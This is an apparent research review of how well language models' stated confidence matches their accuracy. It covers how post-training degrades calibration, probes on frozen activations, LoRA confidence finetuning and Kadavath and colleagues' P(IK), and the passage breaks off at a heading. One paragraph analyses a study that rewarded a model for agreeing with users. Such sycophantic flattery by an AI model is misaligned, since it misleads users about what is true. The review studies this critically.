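If finetuning an assistant to state its confidence lowers its calibration error by 15 points, the finetuning may only have reversed a distortion that post-training introduced. Adjusting a single temperature can lower the error by as much without teaching the model anything. Experiments that start from a base model avoid this problem.

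### Where one temperature falls short

A temperature fitted on one kind of text may not suit another. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature for Llama 2 7B Chat on general instructions and responses, then tested it on MMLU. The calibration error fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. They point out that few tokens in ordinary text carry an answer or fact, so a temperature fitted to all tokens can leave the model overconfident on those few.

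They then added a small network that took the model's last hidden state as input and set a separate temperature for each token. This reduced the calibration error on MMLU to 0.125 and the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.227. The network might have learned something new about which answers were wrong, so its success does not prove that the assistant's output already contained the information.

The uncorrected scores suggest that the original chat model's confidences already separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The bin correction used earlier on GPT-3's percentages would lower the chat model's Brier score from 0.313 to at most 0.224 (0.313 − 0.298²). A constant forecast at the model's true accuracy of 47.4% would score worse, at 0.249.

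On TruthfulQA the same calculation gives at most 0.223, and a constant forecast would score 0.218. Because 0.223 is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that the confidences were uninformative, but there is no sign here that they ranked answers well and were only badly scaled.

The correction an assistant needs can also depend on how the prompt presents an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the damage to the conversational format, citing Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own than when the user supplies it. The two cases may need different temperatures, even though the answer and the evidence for it are the same.

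*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that rescaling cannot fully undo the effects of rewarding a model for agreeing with users. Qwen3-8B was trained on such a reward and then corrected with matrix scaling, which is more flexible than a single temperature. The remaining calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.037 without the sycophantic reward. But before scaling, the reward had raised calibration error by only 0.006, which is well within chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment is poor evidence that any calibration was lost.

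### Base models compared with their post-trained versions

The best-known comparison is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show that GPT-4 was noticeably worse calibrated after post-training than before. Its ability hardly changed. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, although the score rose by nearly 12 points on a chemistry olympiad exam and fell by nearly 7 on the SAT writing section. The plots show calibration but not discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so they are compatible with post-training either destroying the calibration or only hiding it.

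Nakkiran and colleagues found similar damage in semantic confidence. They compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a Zephyr model made from it by supervised finetuning alone, and a Zephyr model that had also been through DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, which points to preference training as the cause in that lineage. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test whether rescaling would repair the DPO model.

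Their wider results suggest that one temperature would not correct calibration for every assistant on every task. When instruction-tuned models reasoned before answering, they tended to be underconfident on the school math problems in GSM8K and overconfident on the harder ones in OpenMathInstruct-2. Lowering confidence would therefore improve calibration on OpenMathInstruct-2 but worsen it on GSM8K. Base models were also underconfident on GSM8K after reasoning, so post-training is not the only cause of the miscalibration.

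Moore and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found mixed results. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, instruction tuning significantly worsened many measures of calibration. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated in most models but very poorly in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. When the models wrote their own answers to the same questions, some measures improved after instruction tuning.

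The improvements are hard to interpret because many of the measures are based on entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens. An entropy of 0.3 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, so instruction tuning could have moved these figures closer to the model's accuracy by coincidence. But the mixed results show that "post-training harms calibration" is too general, because the effect depends on the task and on how researchers measure confidence.

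The most direct evidence of real loss comes from Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions from each of two sets, drawing 12 answers per question. They measured uncertainty by how far the answers differed in meaning, and tested how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. They call this calibration, but they report AUROCs, which depend only on how the answers are ranked, so an error of scale cannot explain the difference between the models.

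| Model and sampling method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 answers to one wording | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| Chat, 12 answers to one wording | 0.792 | 0.681 |
| Base, 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| Chat, 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.836 | 0.731 |

When all samples use the same wording of the question, the chat model's AUROC is eight to ten points lower than the base model's. Spreading the samples over six paraphrases recovers about half of that difference, while the base model hardly benefits. Cox and colleagues found that the chat model's answers depended more on the wording, and they suggest that post-training made the model overfit to particular sequences of tokens.

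Sharpening alone could produce some of the same results. Suppose a base model assigns 86% to its answer to one question and 70% to its answer to another, each with only one alternative. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, the confidences become 99% and 89%, in the same order. Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens them further. At that temperature, the chance that all 12 samples give the favoured answer would be 57% on the first question and 7% on the second for the base model, but 99% and 71% for the sharpened model. The sharpened model's samples would usually be unanimous on both questions, so they would reveal much less of the ranking, even though the probabilities still contain it.

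Sharpening also exaggerates the effect of wording. If the base model gives an answer 60% probability under one phrasing and 40% under another, the sharpened model gives it 73% and 27%. Averaging over phrasings then recovers some of the uncertainty. The chat model may also have lost information, but showing this would require comparing the two models' probabilities or drawing many more samples. The models also gave different answers, and the chat model's mistakes may have been harder to detect. A user who can sample only a few answers loses information whether post-training destroyed it or only hid it.

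### Which training does the damage

The loss function determines whether training rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimises it, on average, by giving the true probability. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and supervised finetuning is proper, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated.

A reward for right answers works differently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the better one has a 60% chance of being right, and the model gives it probability $p$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

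$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p.$$

The cross-entropy loss is lowest at $p=0.6$, where the expected reward is 0.52, but the reward keeps rising up to $p=1$, where it is 0.60. Training on this reward alone therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a blind guess scores better on average than abstaining.

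DPO can also damage calibration, even though its loss is a cross-entropy, and so a proper loss for predicting which of two responses people prefer. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of A over B have grown by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta=0.1$. A model that began with equal probabilities for the two responses would end with about 98% of their combined probability on A, because of a mild preference that may have nothing to do with which answer is true.

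A proper loss does not guarantee calibration either. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which uses the cross-entropy loss, damaged calibration significantly. Synthetic training data with little variety did more harm. Three epochs of RLHF after instruction tuning made little difference. In the Llama 3.1 series that Luo and colleagues tested, supervised finetuning left a calibration error of 0.149, and DPO added another 0.10. In the Zephyr models, nearly all the harm appeared after DPO. Both imitation and preference training can therefore make a model overconfident. These papers used different measures and training data, so they don't reliably rank the methods.

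Imitation can harm calibration through overfitting. On average over new examples, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. But the model trains on a fixed set in which each question has one correct label. It can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its probability for each of those labels towards 100%, even after this has stopped helping on new questions.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured calibration while finetuning Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions with standard cross-entropy. Calibration error on held-out questions was lowest at an early checkpoint and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. The checkpoints came from finetuning, so the result does not apply to early pretraining.

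The finished model answered 81.3% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions. Its calibration error was 0.172, and the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy is 0.187. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98.5%.

The researchers then repeated the finetuning with added penalties for departing from the early checkpoint's predictions and from the structure of its internal features. The calibration error fell to 0.036, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 80.9%. When the penalties were based on a later checkpoint, the error was 0.097, so using the early checkpoint helped. The benefit was smaller on questions unlike the finetuning data. After finetuning on ARC-Easy, the model's calibration error on a set of common-sense questions was 0.254 without the penalties and 0.125 with them.

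These results show that finetuning can degrade good calibration even without reinforcement learning. They don't show whether the finished model had lost its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones or only the correct scale for its confidence, because the main comparisons include neither the AUROC for right and wrong answers nor a simple temperature correction. In experiments that teach models to state their confidence, a model that trains for too long on a few thousand examples may become worse calibrated than it was partway through.

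Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward is suitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's token-level confidence as the reward, with no human labels. Models that began poorly calibrated became better calibrated and more accurate on mathematical and multiple-choice questions. This reward could only have helped if the model's confidence was already higher, on the whole, for better answers.

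## Is the information in the frozen activations, or must finetuning change them?

A base model's activations contain some information about whether its answers will be right. A probe can extract part of this information without changing the model, and its predictions are usually better than chance. But a probe that works on one kind of question often fails on another, and part of what it detects is just how hard or obscure the question is. Kapoor and colleagues got better estimates on open-ended questions by using LoRA to change the activations than by training a probe on the frozen ones. However, their probe used only the model's last layer, so the comparison probably understates how much information the frozen activations contained.

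### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect hallucinations (fluent but false answers), but steering the model by shifting its activations while it ran did not correct them. Another way of steering might have worked, so the model may still use the information.

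A probe may also learn to judge answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For example, if the activations recorded only "17 × 24 = 408", a large probe could learn multiplication and check the answer, even if the model had no information about whether the answer was right.

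Their remedy is a control task that only the probe can learn. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always be tag 17. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

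| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only slightly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second.

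*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a standard check, but the check has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on the random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned less on its own than the probes it was compared with. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. If the activations clearly identify each word, even random tags are easy to learn.

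The greater worry with a correctness probe is that it only recognises hard topics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a similar problem. Its probes use activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting them into another run will lead to the right answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. The equivalent test for a confidence probe would shuffle the labels within each subject.

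### Probes on sixteen datasets

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, looked for uncertainty in frozen models using 16 datasets covering trivia, science, common sense, mathematical word problems and programming. They recorded the activations for each question before the model answered, and labelled the question by whether the answer was right. At every layer, they fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the activations. Its weights define a direction in activation space, and the model's failures tend to lie further along it than its successes.

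The table gives the accuracy of these predictions at the best layer for some of the datasets. The averages in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures for all 16 datasets.

| Base model | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | SVAMP | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.716 | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.444 | 0.729 | 0.674 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.675 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.680 |
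| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.590 | 0.577 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.630 | 0.550 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.717 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.702 |

Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 0.5, which is the right baseline only if the model answered half the questions correctly. They don't report that share. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, a probe that always predicts the more common outcome has an accuracy of $\max(a,\,1-a)$. If the model got 76% of the questions wrong, this probe would score 0.76 without any information about individual questions.

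The PopQA results look suspicious for this reason. PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and the probe does best on the smallest Llama model and worst on the largest. We would expect this order if the probe mostly predicted failure and the smaller models failed more often. On GSM8K, by contrast, the probe on the smallest model's best layer scores only 0.444, while always guessing the more common outcome would score at least 0.5. This suggests that the test set is small or that its balance of correct and incorrect answers differs from the training set's.

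Reporting the best layer also inflates the figures. Suppose a probe has no predictive power and the test set has 100 questions, half of which the model gets right. The probe's accuracy at any one layer has a standard error of five percentage points. If the results from a model's 32 layers were independent, the best would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, about seven points if the 32 layers are equivalent to eight independent ones. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.577 on GSM8K could therefore be chance if the test set was that small, but its 0.757 on TriviaQA is too high for that unless the classes were unbalanced.

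Cohen and colleagues give no error bars, arguing that with nine models and 16 datasets, statistical errors are very likely negligible. Averaging reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing the best layer or correct the chance level. Their results by layer are better evidence that the probes detect a real signal. Accuracy tends to peak between half and three-quarters of the way through the network, whereas the peaks of probes that detected nothing would be scattered over all the layers.

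They also asked some models directly whether they knew the answer to each question. They report correlations with the probes of 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.42 for Qwen3 14B and 0.38 for Mistral 7B, and conclude that the directions reflect the models' estimates of what they know. But they describe correlating the accuracy of the models' statements with the accuracy of the probes. If each correlation is across the 16 datasets, it shows only that the two methods tend to do well on the same datasets. With 16 points, even a correlation of 0.45 has a p-value of about 0.08.

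Further training had no consistent effect on how much information a probe could extract. Cohen and colleagues report that probes improved after instruction tuning and after continued pretraining with an added "I don't know" token, but their plots average over the datasets at each layer. With the best layer for each dataset, instruction tuning raises the average from 68.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowers it from 72.3% to 72.0% for Qwen3 14B. Training with the new token lowers it from 68.9% to 67.3% for Mistral 7B. The clearest benefit they describe is that the tuned models' probes transferred better between datasets.

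### Do many directions count as one latent uncertainty?

In the base models, a probe trained on one dataset usually performed close to chance on the others, and the probe directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions included the mathematical word problems, where a probe trained on one set often did well on the other such sets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several kinds of uncertainty.

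The angles are weak evidence for this. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so an estimated direction contains a lot of noise. If two probes both find the same true direction plus independent noise $k$ times as large, the cosine of the angle between them is about

$$\frac{1}{1+k^2},$$

which is 0.1 when $k=3$. The probes would look unrelated even though they had found the same thing. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found cosines below 0.15 between directions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU in two small models. Yet the ARC direction still helped to choose the right answers in related MMLU subjects.

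Poor transfer is stronger evidence, because noise in a direction would also hurt a probe on its own test questions. But Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy at a fixed threshold, which depends on the scale of the probe's scores as well as how well it ranks answers. A probe trained where the model usually fails will predict failure too often on an easier dataset, even if it ranks the answers there well. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on ranking, and it still fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when *Confidently Wrong* (2026) moved probes between two benchmarks of questions about company filings. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) likewise found that probes for errors generalize across tasks that need the same skill, but not universally.

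*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* trained small linear probes on frozen base models to predict where, in ordinary text, a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. In those places, the smaller model is unsure because it lacks knowledge, not because the text is inherently unpredictable. Probes trained on one domain of text worked on others, which is more encouraging for the idea of a shared signal. Because the labels came from the larger model, the experiment concerns missing knowledge about the next token, not the correctness of a whole answer.

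The elicitation hypothesis doesn't require a single direction for uncertainty, because a base model with separate signals for arithmetic and trivia would still contain information about its reliability before finetuning. But separate signals would make it harder to explain why training on one subject should improve confidence estimates in another. To state its confidence on any question, the model would have to combine the signals and put them on one scale, and finetuning might have to teach it to do that. Cohen and colleagues say something similar, that instruction tuning unifies the different types of uncertainty.

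Separate directions are also consistent with the rival explanation that probes learn surface cues of difficulty. The length of a calculation might predict errors in arithmetic, and the obscurity of a name might predict errors in trivia. These cues have little in common, so probes that relied on them would find different directions and transfer badly. The embedding probe's results in the GPT-3 experiment were ambiguous in the same way.

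### Do the activations contain more than the output?

If a base model's stated confidence is poorly calibrated, this might mean that its activations contain information that never reaches its output. Whether there appears to be such a gap may depend on which output researchers compare with the activations.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers over only 50 labelled questions. They scored each candidate answer by how far its activations lay in the direction of that average difference, and chose the answer with the highest score. On ARC-Challenge, this method answered 66.5% of questions correctly with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% when they chose the answer text to which the model gave the highest probability. Doubling the number of labelled questions didn't help.

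The probability of an answer's text is a poor baseline because it depends on wording and length. Part of the method's advantage may come from the question format, which also had a large effect on calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Comparing the direction with the model's own choice among lettered options would be a fairer test. Another version of the paper has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

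On open questions, the activations may contain more than the model outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on 7.2% of questions, on average, a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although it could rank that answer above every wrong candidate. Like the knowledge behind P(True), this is knowledge about the world and does not necessarily include an estimate of the model's own reliability.

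Activations do add information for detecting errors beyond what the output provides, but often only a little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined the activations of a Qwen and a Llama model with signals from their output. Adding the activations raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database. A probe on the activations alone did better on the identifiers than on the multiple-choice questions, but knowing which identifier the question concerned was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen. A probe can therefore score highly even when the activations add almost no information to the question and the output.

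### Truth or familiarity?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that the signal concerns truth at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues distinguish unassociated errors from associated ones. A model makes an unassociated error when it has learned nothing about a person and guesses, for example, that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. It makes an associated error when it recalls a real association but applies it to the wrong question. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu.

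They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts from the Wikidata database. To classify the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

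| Signal | Llama: unassociated errors | Llama: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

These figures are AUROCs. All three signals detect unassociated errors well, but on associated errors only the probe does clearly better than chance. Popularity, the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does. Much of the probe's success on those errors could therefore come from recognising obscure names, which an outside observer could also do.

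Finetuning had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did no better than chance at telling associated errors from correct answers. When trained to decline questions that had produced associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of such questions.

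This result follows partly from how the errors were classified. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so the method selects the errors that look most like knowledge. Associated errors were also the smaller group, making up 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors, though their share was larger on popular subjects, at 14 of every 48 errors.

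Associated errors don't show that a model lacks calibrated uncertainty. Like forecaster A, a model could give the same confidence to every answer it recalls and be perfectly calibrated on those answers, even though some are associated errors. Cheang and colleagues' results are evidence against an internal signal that marks each answer as true or false, but they are compatible with a model that detects when it is recalling something and estimates well how often such recall is right.

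Later work partly supports their view. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared how well a probe on the activations and features of the prompt predicted correctness. The prompt features included a broad category that already explained much of the difference in difficulty. Using the activations raised accuracy by 2.4 points across all questions, which was within the noise, and lowered it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects. The paper explains that a model should represent a decision to refuse because it makes that decision itself, but need not represent correctness, which depends on whether its answer matches the world.

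*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the model's reasoning separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty and the obscurity of the subject can't explain this, because they are identical for both answers. When a probe compared answers to different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. Looped models apply the same layers repeatedly, so ordinary base models may behave differently.

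Probes also tend to score higher on artificial examples than on a model's own mistakes. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on more plausible true and false statements, including some generated by language models. They only partly confirmed earlier findings about probes, and generalizing to the generated statements remained hard.

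### Frozen probes against LoRA

Kapoor and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reading a model's activations and changing them. They trained three kinds of estimator on the same graded answers, and each one saw both the question and the proposed answer:

- "Probe" is a small neural network that reads the last layer of the frozen model.
- "LoRA" is the same small network, but training can also change the model's activations.
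- "LoRA + Prompt" asks the model in words whether the answer is correct and trains it to choose between "i" for no and "ii" for yes.

The roughly 20,000 graded answers came from 16 benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 of them to fit a temperature, then tested the estimators on MMLU. The frozen probe beat methods that used no graded examples on multiple-choice questions, but good performance required both LoRA and the prompt when the models had to write their own answers. They conclude that frozen features are usually insufficient for estimates that generalize well.

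This seriously challenges the claim that finetuning only relabels information already available in the activations. But the frozen probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the last layer. Cohen and colleagues found the middle layers most informative, and Armstrong and colleagues got their best results between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. The last layer has to produce the next token, and a model may discard other information by then. LoRA can change the earlier layers, so it could carry existing information forward for the small network to use.

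The token position matters as well. Orgad and colleagues detected errors better than earlier methods by reading the activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer. A fairer comparison would let the probe use any layer and position, chosen on a separate set of questions.

The reported averages cover three base models and the chat version of each, so they can't show how large the gap between Probe and LoRA is in base models alone. For example, if post-training had made the chat models' last layer less informative, it would have lowered the frozen probe's average.

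A probe trained on multiple-choice questions also failed to generalize to open ones. LoRA + Prompt did generalize, and it did better on open questions than a probe trained on them. One possible reason is that the question in the prompt is the same in both formats. The model already has some ability to answer whether a statement is correct, so training can improve that ability instead of finding a new direction for each format. This would fit the elicitation hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why the LoRA corrections were necessary.

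### Keeping the finetuned model close to the original

Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty to stop finetuning from changing the model's ordinary predictions too much. It measures how far the finetuned model's distribution over the answer text has moved from the original model's. If $p$ is the original distribution, $q$ the new one and $m$ their average, the penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

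$$\text{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Finetuning | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

The penalty cut the calibration error by almost two-thirds but hardly changed the AUROC. Models finetuned without it therefore ranked answers about as well, but their confidences were much less well calibrated, like forecaster C's. This fits a version of the elicitation hypothesis in which the original model's predictions help keep the finetuned model's confidences calibrated.

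But the penalty may simply prevent overfitting. Training ran for 10,000 steps with 32 examples each, so the models went through the 20,000 examples about 16 times. With that much repetition, they could become overconfident about the graded answers. A penalty that limits how much the model can change would reduce this problem whether or not the original model contained any information about its reliability.

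### What training on wrong answers left intact

Kapoor and colleagues swapped incorrect answers into the training data but kept the original labels, so a model trained on it could learn only which questions tended to be answered wrongly. That model did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Knowing which questions are hard could therefore explain the frozen probe's entire performance, although similar scores don't prove that both used the same cues. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the frozen probe on open-ended questions, even though the embeddings came from networks that hadn't produced the answers.

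The additional success of LoRA + Prompt needs a different explanation, because it depended on the relation between question and answer. Finetuning may have taught the models to apply their knowledge of the world more reliably when judging answers. That would elicit knowledge of the world, but not necessarily knowledge about the model itself. It would also allow one model to judge another's answers, as Kapoor and colleagues found. This experiment used only the three instruction-tuned models, so it is indirect evidence about base models.

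### What a thousand graded examples can teach

Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded examples used for finetuning from 200 to 20,000 and found that 1,000 helped almost as much as 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

One interpretation is that a thousand examples are too few to teach a model from scratch to judge answers on the 57 subjects in MMLU. A thousand right-or-wrong labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while a rank-8 correction to a single large matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers. The labels alone can't determine all those numbers, so most of what the finetuned model does must depend on features from pretraining.

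On the other reading, a thousand examples are enough to learn error rates. Spread evenly over the 16 training benchmarks, they would give about 62 graded answers per benchmark, enough to estimate each success rate with a standard error of about six percentage points. The model would need existing features to recognise the type of question, but it would learn how reliable it is from the labels.

The two readings can both be partly right. A model that had only memorised error rates by subject should do worse on unfamiliar subjects. The training data contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt performed about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the others. This is evidence against memorised error rates alone, although the model could have learned more general signs of difficulty that also apply to new subjects.

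The AUROC continued to improve as the number of finetuning examples grew. Correcting only the scale of an existing confidence would have left it unchanged, so finetuning was also improving how the models ranked answers. The models might have been learning new cues or getting better at finding an existing signal. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 50 examples to find a useful direction, but their task was to choose between given answers, which may have been easier.

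Kapoor and colleagues also tested LoRA + Prompt on programming problems, although the training data contained none. Compared with an untrained True/False prompt, it raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 66.2% to 85.1% and cut its calibration error from 70.2% to 21.4%. Llama 2 7B's AUROC rose from 56.9% to 80.0%, but its calibration error also rose, from 41.0% to 46.4%. The ranking therefore carried over to programming for both models, though Llama's AUROC is very uncertain because it had so few correct solutions. Llama solved only 3.2% of the problems, so its confidence was still far too high, averaging about 50% if it was overconfident throughout.

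## Does trained confidence track the model's own knowledge, or only which questions are hard?

Trained confidence mostly tracks which questions are hard for language models in general. A second model trained on which questions the first got right and wrong usually predicts the first model's errors about as well as the first model itself can. But models seem to have a small advantage in predicting their own errors, and the clearest evidence comes from factual questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

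If another system can predict a model's errors as well as the model can, the model's good confidence estimates are not evidence of self-knowledge, even if finetuning elicited them from what the model learned in pretraining.

### How Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK)

Anyone who knows the facts can estimate P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, regardless of who proposed it. Kadavath and colleagues wanted a measure of the model's own knowledge, so they trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer correctly, from the question alone.

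To produce the training data, the model answered each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss on those 30 copies is lowest when P(IK) is two-thirds, so together they act as a single label of two-thirds. These labels are much more specific than the ones in the GPT-3 experiment, where every question in a sub-task got the same success rate.

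The labels measure success, which isn't always the same as knowledge. In an example the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could succeed about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

P(IK) came from a value head, a small extra output that converts the activations at the last token of the question into a probability. Kadavath and colleagues finetuned the whole network along with the value head. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, hoping that examples in the prompt would help on unfamiliar tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head.

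### Transfer from trivia to other tasks

On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. The researchers then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, Lambada (supplying a missing word in a story) and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on the word problems in GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC: trained on trivia | AUROC: trained on four tasks | Brier score: trained on trivia | Brier score: trained on four tasks |
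|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest. After training on trivia alone, AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia, but the Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. Like forecaster C, the model ranked questions well but put its probabilities on the wrong scale.

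On Lambada, both the ranking and the scale were poor. The model gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the score from always predicting 50%, which is at most 0.25. On unfamiliar tasks, the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but made the model overconfident there, so the scale depended on the training data.

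If a model tends to be more confident on the arithmetic questions it gets right, that is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Long sums look harder than short ones to any reader, so a model that had learned from trivia to give hard-looking questions low confidence might show the same pattern without any information about its own abilities.

### The effect of relevant articles and hints

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although Kadavath and colleagues had trained it only on questions without added context. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

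On GSM8K, P(IK) also generally rose as hints in the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Flawed solutions from the model's own failed attempts raised it less, and solutions to unrelated problems lowered it.

P(IK) depended on more than the topic, because a memorised success rate for questions about rodeo would not have changed when the article was added to the prompt. But an outside observer would also expect a model to do better when the prompt contains the answer, so the rise from 18% to 78% doesn't show that P(IK) describes this model in particular.

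### Two base models with different pretraining text

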